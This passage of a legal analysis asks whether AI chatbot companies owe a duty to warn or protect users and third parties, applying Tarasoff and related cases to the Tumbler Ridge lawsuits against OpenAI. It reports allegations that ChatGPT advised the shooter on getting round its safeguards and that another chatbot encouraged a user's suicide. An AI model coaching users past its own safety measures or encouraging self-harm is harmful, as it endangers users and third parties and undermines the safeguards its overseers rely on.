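The most detailed ruling concerns Experience Project, a site where anonymous users joined groups with names such as "I like dogs" and "I Love Heroin". Wesley Greer asked in a heroin group where he could buy the drug in Jacksonville, Florida, and the site emailed him when a dealer posted in the same group. Greer bought heroin from the dealer in August 2015 and died the next day because it contained fentanyl. His mother sued the site's operator. The trial judge, in the Northern District of California's *Dyroff v. Experience Project, et al*, accepted that a website's duty to warn could come either from a special relationship with its customers or from a risk it had created. But in *Dyroff v. The Ultimate Software Group, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found that section 230 protected the operator and that it owed Greer no duty in any case. The court reasoned that the site's recommendations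 and emails worked the same way whatever a group discussed, so they had not made him worse off. The judges wrote that "no website could function" if such neutral features created a duty, in a passage quoted in *A Significant Section 230 Defense Win in the Ninth Circuit* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Courts have generally held that a paid membership or subscription does not by itself create a special relationship, according to the law firm Fenwick's note *9th Circ. Limits CDA Immunity From Failure To Warn Cases*. Even a company that arranges in-person meetings can avoid liability. In 2022 a California appeal court rejected negligence claims against Uber by women whose attackers had posed as Uber drivers.

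The two main reasons for these decisions are that users of a dating site or forum keep control of their own safety, since they can decline to meet a stranger, and that the operator treats everybody's messages alike. The first reason applies to chatbots almost unchanged, but the second does not.

### Users

A chatbot replies to what a particular user has just said, so its developer cannot claim, as Experience Project's operator did, to have supplied a neutral tool. Some chatbots also draw on earlier conversations, which encourages users to confide in them and gives the company a record of months of decline instead of one strange remark. Monitoring gives the company a chance to intervene. A company that scans conversations for signs of suicide or violence is in much the same position as the UCLA team that met weekly, although software does most of the reading.

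None of this gives the company physical control of anyone. A user can close the app, as Beckman could have stayed at home. But UCLA's students were free to leave too. The university controlled the laboratory, and an AI company has at least as much control over the conversation, since it trains the model, sets its instructions and can end the exchange. By analogy with *Regents*, a court could recognise a narrow relationship covering dangers that come to light in the conversation, and require reasonable care in how the service responds. The company might have to interrupt a role-play, give the number of a crisis line or, if the user is a child, alert a parent. It would have no general duty to look after the user.

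The best precedent for an AI company is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a man who died by suicide sued his church counsellors, who were not therapists. The California Supreme Court held that the counsellors had no duty to prevent his death because they had no custody of him or control over him. Counsellors, like chatbots, converse with people and remember what they say, so these features alone probably do not create a duty to protect under *Nally*. A plaintiff would answer that the court has since found a university's control over its classrooms sufficient without custody, and that a chatbot company has more control than the church did because it designs the chatbot. Still, Justice Kruger cited *Nally* in 2021 without any sign of disapproval, and an adult user who claimed that the company owed more than ordinary care in the model's replies would have a difficult case.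 A child would have a stronger one, because courts have long recognised that adults who take charge of children must protect them.

Users injured by the model's own replies, as in the faulty-advice case, do not need a special relationship with the developer to be owed a duty. The relationship matters when the model did nothing wrong. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her husband has threatened to kill her, the model replies sensibly, and a reviewer sees the flagged conversation but takes no action.

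If a court found a special relationship between an AI company and its user, it would then apply the Rowland factors to a category of conduct. That category would be something like a company learning from a conversation that a user's life is in danger and failing to take reasonable steps to protect them.

The test for foreseeability in *Regents* was whether a university could foresee that careless handling of violent students might lead to injury, not whether UCLA could have predicted the particular stabbing in that case. The judges noted that universities had been preparing for such attacks since a student killed dozens of people at Virginia Tech in 2007. A company that screens conversations for threats to life has likewise shown that it expects such threats.

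*Certainty of injury* rarely matters when somebody has died or been physically wounded. It would matter more if a user claimed only that a companion chatbot had left him lonely or distressed.

The closeness of the connection between conduct and harm puts the company in a clearly better position than UCLA. Someone else's crime does not break the connection if that crime was to be expected. But Thompson attacked Rosen in a class that the university was running, whereas the husband would attack at home, far from anything the company controls.

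*Moral blame.* UCLA knew much more about Thompson than Rosen did, and the judges said this gap in knowledge and control tipped the balance slightly in Rosen's favour. The chatbot user already knows that her husband has threatened her, so the company has less of an advantage over her. The balance shifts towards the user when the user is a child or too ill to judge the danger.

*Preventing future harm.* UCLA warned that a duty would lead universities to expel troubled students and stop offering them therapy. The judges replied that disability law limits expulsions and that competition for students would discourage universities from dismantling their safety programmes. Both replies are weaker for a chatbot company, which can stop looking at conversations or make its model refuse to discuss suicide. That risk seems to be the company's strongest argument for an exception, though it could also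 support a duty to monitor with reasonable care.

*Burden.* UCLA already had trained staff, and the University of California had raised registration fees by 3 per cent in 2007 to pay for better mental health services. Large AI companies can also afford reviewers, but they have vastly more users, who confide in them about all sorts of things. A false alarm mostly harms the user, particularly if the company calls the police. A court would have little concern about the burden of a duty to display a crisis line, but it might be concerned about the burden of a duty to report people.

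UCLA gave no reason to doubt that universities could buy insurance, and the judges saw no obstacle to it. To argue that insurance is unavailable, an AI company would need evidence that insurers refuse to cover this risk or charge a prohibitive price for it.

The factors support giving these companies a modest duty rather than excusing them altogether. The duty would start when a company becomes aware of a serious danger and would consist mainly of steps taken inside the conversation.

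### The public

Special relationships do not create a duty to the public at large, because they cover only limited groups of people. If police officers have no special relationship with the people they serve, a software company is very unlikely to have one with everyone its users might meet. The same problem arises in the bystander case, where the people who run another company's flawed software have no relationship with the developer that found the flaw. A few may subscribe to that developer's chatbot, but a subscription alone would probably not create a special relationship.

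When a model is stolen, victims have less need of a special relationship. Kruger discusses a 1984 decision about a company that left a truck unsecured in a high-crime area, where a thief took it and someone was injured. The 1984 court spoke loosely of special circumstances that create a duty to control others, but Kruger explains that the duty came from the owner's ordinary obligation to take care in its own conduct. A car owner is not usually liable just because a thief took the car and hurt someone, but leaving a vehicle unguarded in certain places makes misuse more likely. A developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly is open to the same argument.

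Canadian judges have been less receptive. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), a minor was hurt in a car stolen from a commercial garage. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage had no positive duty to guard against theft by minors, and that the evidence did not show it should have foreseen someone driving a stolen car dangerously. Chamberlain, in *Of Car Thieves, Optical Illusions, and Social Hosts*, criticises the majority for arguably asking what this particular defendant would have foreseen, and finds that appeal courts have since described fairly common events as rare. Even on that narrow test, a developer whose own evaluations showed that a model could help with cyberattacks would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen a thief using the model for an attack.

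### People whom users threaten

A person whom a user threatens is harder to classify, because she does not use the service but the company may know her name. *Regents* offers her little support. UCLA owed its duty to Rosen as an enrolled student, and the court declined to decide whether the university also had a duty to control Thompson. If he had stabbed a stranger in the street, the decision would have given that stranger no claim.

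She must therefore show that the company had control over the user. Her best comparison in *Brown* is USA Taekwondo, which could discipline the coach and bar him. An AI company can similarly suspend or ban a user. But a ban from competitions kept the coach away from the events where he met young athletes, while a ban from a chatbot doesn't stop an attacker from finding a weapon and a victim, and he may switch to a rival service. The company therefore has very little control if control means the ability to prevent the violence itself, but a good deal if the ability to interrupt the planning is enough, especially when the user is working out the attack with the model.

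Canadian law, which takes a different starting point, may govern some of the current suits against OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) arose from a New Year's party in Ottawa where guests brought their own alcohol and the hosts served only some champagne at midnight. Desmond Desormeaux, whom the hosts knew to be a heavy drinker, probably drank twelve beers in two and a half hours. One host walked him to his car and asked if he was all right, and he said there was no problem. He then drove into another car, killing one passenger and leaving the teenager Zoe Childs paralysed from the waist down.

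Chief Justice McLachlin held that the hosts owed Childs no duty of care. There was no finding that they knew, or ought to have known, how drunk their guest was that night, and his history of drunk driving did not make the accident reasonably foreseeable. Even if it had been foreseeable, the complaint was about a failure to act, and McLachlin saw no reason to impose a positive duty to act.

McLachlin described three situations in which Canadian courts impose a duty to protect others. In the first, the defendant draws people into an obvious risk that it created or controls, such as a dangerous sliding competition on inner tubes. The second is a relationship of supervision, such as a teacher's with a pupil. The third is a public function, or a business that carries implied responsibilities to the public. Bars fall into this third group, and they can owe a duty to other road users as well as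 to their customers. McLachlin did not treat these situations as strict categories. She asked whether the defendant had contributed to the risk or controlled it, whether intervening would respect people's autonomy, and whether anyone reasonably relied on the defendant.

A person threatened by a chatbot user has not accepted an invitation into any risk, and an adult user is not the company's pupil. That leaves the comparison with a bar, which is more promising than anything on the American lists because a bar's duty extends to people who never went inside. Like a bar, an AI company sells a service to the public and can refuse a customer. But a bar supplies the alcohol that makes the customer dangerous, and the company does something similar only if its model helps the user plan the harm. If the user merely confided in the model, the company looks more like the hosts of the Ottawa party, with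 the important difference that its staff may have known exactly what the user intended.

The victim would also have trouble showing reliance. McLachlin stressed that bars are strictly regulated and that the public counts on them to follow the rules. People have less reason to count on a chatbot company to report a customer, unless a law requires it or the company has said that it will. McLachlin also thought that an adult's decision to drink at a party was his own business, but this argument from autonomy is much weaker when a customer is planning to kill someone.

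The relationship between therapist and patient, in section 41 of the Restatement, resembles the company's position more closely than a bar's or a sports body's does. A therapist may have little power over a patient who goes home after each session, but hears what the patient intends to do.

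## The duty to warn about a dangerous person: Tarasoff and its limits

The duty of therapists to protect other people from their patients goes back to the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in Berkeley, California, on 27 October 1969. The California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) gives the facts as her parents alleged them. That August, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the university's hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tarasoff.

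Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should go into a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought him rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter and told staff to destroy Moore's notes and not to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her soon after she returned.

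Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. State law made the therapists immune from liability for failing to confine Poddar, but the court allowed the claim that they had failed to give a warning. It dismissed the claim against the police, who had heard about the threat from Moore but had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

### The court's reasoning

Justice Tobriner, who wrote for the majority, held that the therapists' relationship with Poddar was enough for an exception to the no-duty rule, although they had no relationship with Tarasoff. Earlier California cases had involved defendants with ties to both the attacker and the victim, so Tobriner looked to other states, where courts had made doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient. He also relied on a 1967 federal case in which the Veterans Administration sent a mental patient to work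 on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The farmer let the patient come and go in his free time, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

The judges first ruled for the parents in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), where they described a duty to warn. After rehearing the case in 1976, they described a duty to protect. If a therapist concludes that a patient is seriously likely to attack someone, or would have concluded this by using ordinary professional skill, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning her, telling someone who will pass the warning on, calling the police, or taking other steps the situation requires. The wider wording would suit a company that can do things a therapist cannot, such as closing an account.

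The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner replied that the law requires only the skill of a reasonable member of the profession, and that these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing correctly. He thought some unnecessary warnings were acceptable because other warnings might save lives, and a warning burdens a patient much less than confinement does. On confidentiality, he pointed to a California statute that already removed legal privilege from a patient's statements if disclosure was necessary to prevent danger. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," he wrote. But he said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, because patients carry out very few of them.

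Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the violence. He would have dropped the part of the rule about what a therapist should have predicted, which he thought led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". He also doubted that the therapists needed to do more than notify the police.

Justice Clark, in dissent, expected the ruling to increase violence. He argued that some people would avoid treatment for fear of exposure, while others would hide the thoughts that most needed treating or lose trust in their therapist. He also expected therapists to protect themselves from lawsuits by warning too often or sending too many patients to hospital. One study he cited followed 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but who were transferred to them after a US Supreme Court decision. Over the next year, only seven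 committed or threatened acts dangerous enough to send them back.

Tobriner called such forecasts speculative. Lawyers had predicted similar damage from an earlier ruling on disclosure, he wrote, and it did not appear to have happened. Neither judge had much evidence about how patients would respond to Tarasoff.

### Four premises

The rule in *Tarasoff* rests on four premises:

- the defendant has a relationship with the dangerous person
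- the defendant knows about the danger, or would know about it by meeting the standards of their profession
- the defendant can reasonably identify the victim
- the defendant can take a step that would help.

Later courts have disagreed about how much each of these requires.

### Relationship and knowledge

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court considered whether the rule extends to counsellors who are not therapists. Kenneth Nally was in hospital after an overdose when he told two pastors that he was sorry he had not managed to kill himself. The pastors told nobody, because they assumed the staff knew how unstable he was. Less than three weeks later he shot himself. The court found that the pastors had no duty, partly because they lacked control over him and partly for policy reasons. It feared that a duty to refer suicidal people to doctors would stifle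 free and religious counselling, and it saw no practical way to set standards for the clergy of many different faiths. Neither concern has much force when the defendant is a company selling AI subscriptions.

The court left open whether counsellors who present themselves as professionals could be liable. Justice Kaufman, who agreed with the outcome but not with the ruling on duty, thought the church's counsellors had claimed professional competence. One of the church's manuals listed deep depression, suicide and schizophrenia among the problems a pastoral counsellor could handle. Kaufman would have required the pastors to recognise the limits of their competence and advise Nally to see a doctor, and he thought they had done so. Under his approach, a company that markets a chatbot as emotional support would be more likely to owe a duty than one that sells a coding assistant.

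In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court took a broader view of the relationship. Howard Ashby, a psychiatrist, had treated Jan DeMeerleer as an outpatient for nearly nine years. DeMeerleer sometimes talked about suicide and killing people, but he never named his partner, Rebecca Schiering, or her children as possible victims. In July 2010, about three months after his last appointment and shortly after Schiering left him, he killed her and her nine-year-old son, tried to kill another of her sons, and then killed himself.

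Ashby conceded that he had a special relationship with DeMeerleer, but argued that a psychiatrist has too little control over an outpatient to owe a duty to the patient's victims. The majority replied that a defendant's responsibility depends on the control he actually has. A psychiatrist can monitor an outpatient more closely, check that he takes his medication and involve his family. The majority gave control less weight than whether the relationship was "definite, established, and continuing" and the insight it gave the psychiatrist into the patient.

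A plaintiff could argue that months of conversation with a chatbot also create a continuing relationship, and that the company can see things nobody else can. But the Washington judges also relied on society's expectation that mental health professionals will identify and control dangerous patients. Users have no similar expectation of chatbot companies.

The cases also differ over what the therapist knew. Ashby's last notes recorded that DeMeerleer was having suicidal thoughts but would not act on them. An expert witness said that Ashby should have asked more questions and arranged follow-up appointments, and might then have discovered the danger to Schiering and her children. A therapist in Washington may therefore be liable for failing to discover a threat. Such a claim depends on professional standards for when a psychiatrist should ask more questions. People who review flagged chatbot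 conversations have no such standards, so a court would struggle to decide what they should have concluded.

### Victims and useful steps

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered a threat against no particular person. The county had custody of James, a juvenile offender who said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he was released. It sent him home to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbours about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The county had a close relationship with James and knew of the danger, so the main question was whether it had to warn anyone when it could not tell which child he would attack.

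The majority held that it did not. Tobriner had said in *Tarasoff* that whether a therapist must work out who the victim is should depend on the circumstances, but the judges now required a "readily identifiable" victim. They borrowed an example from a law review in which one person in a thousand will kill and a test is right 95 per cent of the time. Among 100,000 people, the test would identify 95 of the 100 killers, but also 4,995 harmless people, or about 53 for every killer it found.

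The judges also doubted that warnings would help. California had more than 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and they thought that frequent general warnings would soon lose their effect. Police had no duty to act on a warning and could not guard every possible victim. A mother would probably not tell the neighbours that her son was dangerous.

Tobriner dissented, arguing that a defendant's ability to identify the victim affects which precautions are reasonable, but not whether there is a duty to take any. A doctor who prescribes a drug that makes driving dangerous must warn the patient, even though nobody knows whom the patient might hit. The county could have told James's mother about the threat so that she could watch him and keep him away from small children.

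Washington has sided with Tobriner on this point. In *Volk* the majority held that psychiatrists must take reasonable care to protect all foreseeable victims, even those the patient has not named, and left a jury to decide whether the attack on Schiering's family was foreseeable.

Even when the victim is known, a claim can fail if the step the defendant left out would not have helped. In *Tarasoff*, Moore had already told the police about Poddar, so the parents had to argue that a direct warning would have achieved more. In *Nally*, five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined the young man in his last weeks, and his parents had refused a psychiatrist's offer to have him committed. Another referral from a pastor would probably have changed little.

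California courts treat the danger of suicide differently. Hospitals and their doctors must take reasonable precautions for suicidal patients on their wards. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a woman who had killed herself sued her outpatient psychiatrist. They had waited too long to sue, but the appeal court said that a psychiatrist who takes inadequate precautions for a suicidal outpatient can be liable for malpractice. It refused to extend *Tarasoff* to require psychiatrists to tell parents about a patient's suicidal thoughts, and the California Supreme Court approved that limit in *Nally*. By analogy, an AI company might have to respond carefully to a suicidal user without having to report the user to anyone.

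### State laws

The therapist's duty spread across much of the United States within about a decade of the 1976 decision, according to *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* (Herbert and Young, 2002). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to disclose a threat without requiring it, and four with neither rule. Other counts differ. Coverys, an insurer, lists four states with no duty (Maine, Nevada, North Carolina and North Dakota), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. An older study, *The Tarasoff Rule*, lists six states with no guidance from statutes or case law, including Arkansas, Kansas and New Mexico.

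California's legislature narrowed the duty in 1985. Under California Civil Code § 43.92, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to predict a patient's violence, or to protect someone from it, only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". This comes close to the rule Mosk wanted, because a therapist who hears no threat is not liable for failing to see the danger. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), an appeal court held that the therapist need not hear the threat directly from the patient.

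Until 2013, California's statute referred to a therapist's failure to "warn of and protect from" violence (California Legislature, *AB 733*, 2006). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1134* (2012) removed the reference to warning, leaving only protection, but legislators asked courts to keep interpreting the statute as before. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police has met the duty, though the article *Back to the Past in California* describes notification as only one way to meet it. A separate, stricter California rule requires licensed psychotherapists to report a patient who makes a serious threat of violence to the local police within 24 hours, according to CAMFT's *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide for family therapists.

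*Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* examined 70 appellate cases on this duty from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts for plaintiffs. Statutes that require a warning seemed to protect clinicians best, while those that merely permit one may increase their liability. The study also mentions a psychiatrist held liable for breach of confidentiality after giving a warning. AI companies might likewise prefer a clear duty to report certain threats over a vague permission to do so, since they could be sued for either reporting a user or staying silent.

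These statutes do not cover AI companies. California's, for example, applies only to psychotherapists as state law defines them. If a court extended the common-law duty to a chatbot company, the company could not rely on the immunity these statutes give therapists who never heard a threat. It might then face a broader duty than a California psychiatrist, unless the court applied similar limits.

### Lior's proposal for AI companies

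Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for extending the duty to AI companies. She begins with OpenAI's decision not to tell police about a user whose account it had suspended, and who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. In her view, a company may learn of serious risks through its users' conversations, as a therapist does through treatment. She thinks courts can adapt the reasoning in *Tarasoff* to new relationships if they consider the nature of the relationship and how reliable the information is.

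Lior also thinks that confidentiality is less of an obstacle for AI companies. A therapist who warns someone breaks a professional promise to a patient. Some scholars have proposed that technology companies should owe users similar duties as "information fiduciaries", but the law has not widely adopted the idea. She concludes that weak privacy rules, though often criticized, make it easier to justify a duty to disclose threats.

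This answers one objection to the duty but gives no reason for it. The therapist's promise of confidentiality is part of what makes the relationship special, and a company that promises less has a weaker relationship with its users. Clark also worried about how patients would behave, whatever the formal privacy rules. Users who think a reviewer may call the police could stop confiding in a chatbot even if the company never promised them secrecy.

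Lior acknowledges that predicting violence is difficult even for trained clinicians, and that the reviewers of chatbot conversations are not clinicians. She expects many false positives because violent language is so common online. To keep the duty narrow, she proposes in a later article, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, that it should arise only when an automated system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it, with an initial focus on the most serious and credible threats. This would limit the number of decisions that companies must defend in court, but it would not make the reviewers any better at judging threats. Mosk's version of the rule would help more, because a company would have a duty only if its reviewers actually concluded that the user was dangerous. But a company with careless reviewers would escape liability.

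Therapists see perhaps dozens of patients, while AI companies have hundreds of millions of users. If the 95 per cent test in *Thompson* were applied to 100 million users, 100 of whom were going to kill someone, it would flag 95 of those 100 and about five million harmless people. Human reviewers could rule out most of the harmless people, but they would have to read a great many private conversations to do so. Lior also warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and give governments access to sensitive information, possibly in breach of the constitutional limits on searches. Under her proposal, companies would probably prevent staff from reading conversations unless a classifier flagged them.

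If companies stopped monitoring to avoid such a duty, Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, given clear evidence that serious harm can occur. That seems plausible for a company that switches off a working classifier after learning of an attack. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a company that never built a classifier, or one that encrypts conversations so its own staff can't read them. A court that faulted those choices would be requiring companies to look for danger, which goes beyond the duty to act on a flagged conversation.

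The victim in Tarasoff was easy to identify, but in many violent conversations with chatbots the user mentions no particular target. Lior notes that some courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable while others require a closer connection between the risk and the victim, and she leaves the standard for AI to future courts. Her narrow trigger does not solve this problem, because a reviewer can be sure that a user is dangerous without knowing whom he will attack.

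She would also consider a duty to protect users from themselves. Her example is a lawsuit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, which alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. She suggests that Google could have limited his access or alerted the authorities, and that users could name an emergency contact. Limiting access fits the suicide cases better than alerting others, since *Bellah* rejected a duty to disclose. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot encouraged Gavalas to kill himself. If that is true, the family can argue that Google helped cause his death and does not need to rely on *Tarasoff*.

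### Applying the premises to the flagged-user case

In the flagged-user case, the relationship premise is the first to fail. The user is the developer's customer, not its patient, and the company has not undertaken to treat or supervise him. Its staff's knowledge of the danger does not make up for that, just as knowledge did not for the Berkeley police or the pastors in *Nally*. For the victim's family to succeed, a court would have to decide that running a chatbot, monitoring its conversations and reviewing the alarming ones creates a relationship with the user that carries a duty to others. *Volk* is probably the best authority for that step, especially if the user had confided in the chatbot for months and the company had promoted it for emotional support. Even then, the step would be a considerable extension.

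The next difficulty would be whether the victim could be identified. If the user named his former wife, recognising the relationship would bring the case close to *Tarasoff*. If he described an attack on a particular school, the family could cite a passage in *Thompson* that allows for liability to an identifiable group "who can be effectively warned", since a school can be warned. If he spoke only of killing as many people as possible, California's rule would defeat the claim unless the court adopted Tobriner's dissent or followed Washington. The *Thompson* majority's doubts about warning the police would be weaker here. In 1980 they imagined officers trying to guard a whole neighbourhood, but a company can often tell the police who the dangerous person is and what he has been planning, which may be enough for them to question him.

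Whether the knowledge premise holds depends on what the reviewers concluded. If they decided that the user was about to attack someone and did nothing, even Mosk would probably accept that it holds. If they honestly judged that he was only fantasising, the family would have to show that competent reviewers would have seen the danger. Because the reviewers have no professional standard to be judged by, the family might rely on the company's own written rules about when to contact the police.

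## The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The people suing OpenAI over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that its trained investigators judged a ChatGPT user to be a credible threat and recommended calling the police, and that their superiors refused. If the plaintiffs can prove this, a court would have to decide whether a company that knew of the danger owed any duty to strangers who may never have used its product. It would not need to decide what competent reviewers should have noticed. No court appears to have ruled on the question of duty by early December 2026.

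### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar. One of the complaints gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning", according to the NPR report *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

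OpenAI accepts most of this outline. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company has admitted that the conversations were worrying enough for a ban and that the shooter evaded the ban with another account. It says it learned of the second account only after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, though an apology does not concede that the company had a legal duty to do so.

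*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees discussed whether to call the police before the company decided against it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, has since referred to "our original referral decision", which confirms that somebody considered the matter and decided.

The two sides disagree about who decided not to alert the police, and why. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The newer complaints add that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief",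 a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco, bringing the victims' claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia then sued in the same court. Niki Sharma, its attorney general at the time, announced the suit on 21 September, and officials said any proceeds would support the town and help pay for a new school (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s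 chat history*). The province's claim may raise a further problem, because a court could find that OpenAI owed a duty to the people in the building but not to the government that paid for it.

### Four possible grounds for a duty

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Their allegations include four grounds for a duty, three of which concern a failure to prevent harm.

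A special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter is the basis for a duty that is closest to the therapist cases. The victims had no relevant connection with OpenAI, so they would have to rely on the company's connection with its user. The best evidence that OpenAI had control over her is that it banned her, but both sides can use the ban. OpenAI can say that banning her achieved nothing, because she registered again. The plaintiffs can compare the company to USA Taekwondo, which suspended a coach and then let him back into its competitions. But USA Taekwondo allegedly knew that the coach had returned, whereas OpenAI says it did not know that Van Rootselaar had.

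The reviewers' knowledge is the strongest part of the plaintiffs' story, but knowledge alone is a weak ground for a duty. The campus police in *Tarasoff* had also heard about the threat, and the court dismissed the claim against them. What the reviewers knew would matter a great deal if a court first accepted a special relationship. The allegations might then satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrower standard. Under California's rule, however, the plaintiffs would also have to show a readily identifiable victim, and "real people" is less specific than a named person or school.

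British Columbia relies heavily on the same knowledge, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". But about eight months passed between the flag and the attack, so the plaintiffs must show that police action in the summer of 2025 would still have made a difference in February.

A third ground is OpenAI's practice of referring some users to the police. The company employed investigators for this work and, according to Kwon, sets standards for when to report. A plaintiff can argue that OpenAI took on the task and did it badly. This is still a complaint about failing to protect, but it draws on the law of promises and undertakings. The province adds that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe". In its clearest public statement of the practice, OpenAI wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of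 harm to others". The date weakens this as evidence, because OpenAI wrote it in April 2026, after the attack, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have relied on it beforehand.

The remaining ground is that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the shooter. This is an allegation of causing harm, so the plaintiffs do not need to show a special relationship if they can prove it. They allege that an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent material. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that the chatbot advised her on how to get round its safeguards.

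This ground also changes how a court might see the second account. OpenAI had no obligation to keep looking for her after the ban if it was only a bystander with useful information, but if its product was adding to the danger, a weak check for returning banned users is part of running the product carelessly.

The aiding and abetting claim is harder to prove than the negligence claim because it ordinarily requires a defendant who knew about the wrong and gave substantial help. The investigators knew about the user in June 2025, but nobody alleges that they helped her. The alleged help came from ChatGPT, and the law does not automatically attribute a chatbot's knowledge to the company as it would an employee's. For the months after the ban, the plaintiffs need to connect the investigators' knowledge to ChatGPT's alleged help, and OpenAI contests that connection by saying it did not know about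 the second account.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, and a less redacted version of its motion became public on 7 December. IT之家 reports that the company denies having the special duty to warn that psychotherapists have when a patient explicitly threatens a particular person. That is the narrow form of the therapist's duty, close to California's 1985 statute. Under that form, OpenAI could win even if a court treated it as a therapist, unless the conversations identified a target.

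The argument addresses the three failure-to-prevent grounds but not the fourth. IT之家 points out that denying a duty to warn is different from denying what the chatbot wrote.

OpenAI cites the transcripts to dispute the claim that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These figures make it harder to argue that ChatGPT generally encouraged her. But they don't include the number of dangerous requests it answered, and a few useful answers could matter more than all the refusals.

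The model's refusals may also help the plaintiffs show what OpenAI knew. If most of them came before the ban, they suggest how much information the investigators had when the company decided against a referral. If most came afterwards, the plaintiffs will ask why no one noticed the user again when the model kept refusing their requests.

OpenAI also disputes the allegation about the autumn update. It says that after a series of safety messages, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model, said she would switch to other AI tools, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. This helps OpenAI on causation because it suggests that the newer safeguards worked and that she may have used another company's product instead, but it is a weaker answer to a claim that ChatGPT had already helped her.

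All this evidence may carry limited weight at this stage, because the judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Federal judges may read an entire document that a complaint relies on heavily, so they could consider the full transcripts, but they are not supposed to use them to settle disputes that a jury should decide.

OpenAI's other main argument is that the cases belong in British Columbia. American judges can dismiss a case that a foreign court is much better placed to hear, and they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to a local plaintiff's. In September the company filed dozens of motions making this argument, stressing that the shooting involves the province's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", and that the witnesses and records are there. This list suggests that OpenAI may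 later dispute causation by pointing to other institutions that might have stopped the attack.

How convincing this is depends on which events the case is about. The evidence about the shooting and how the police would have responded to a call is mostly in Canada. OpenAI holds the evidence about who reviewed the account and who refused to refer it. Sharma explained the choice to sue in California by saying that the decision not to report had been made in the United States.

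Her suit also weakens OpenAI's position. The company had argued that the province's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs" California's, and within days the province chose a California court. That makes the argument awkward, because the government whose interest OpenAI cited would rather have the case heard elsewhere. The province's choice does not decide the question, since the judge must also consider the convenience of witnesses and the court.

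Money is probably another reason for suing in California, since Canadian courts cap compensation for pain and suffering. But a judge in San Francisco could keep the cases and still decide that Canadian law governs whether OpenAI owed a duty.

### The ruling on the chat logs

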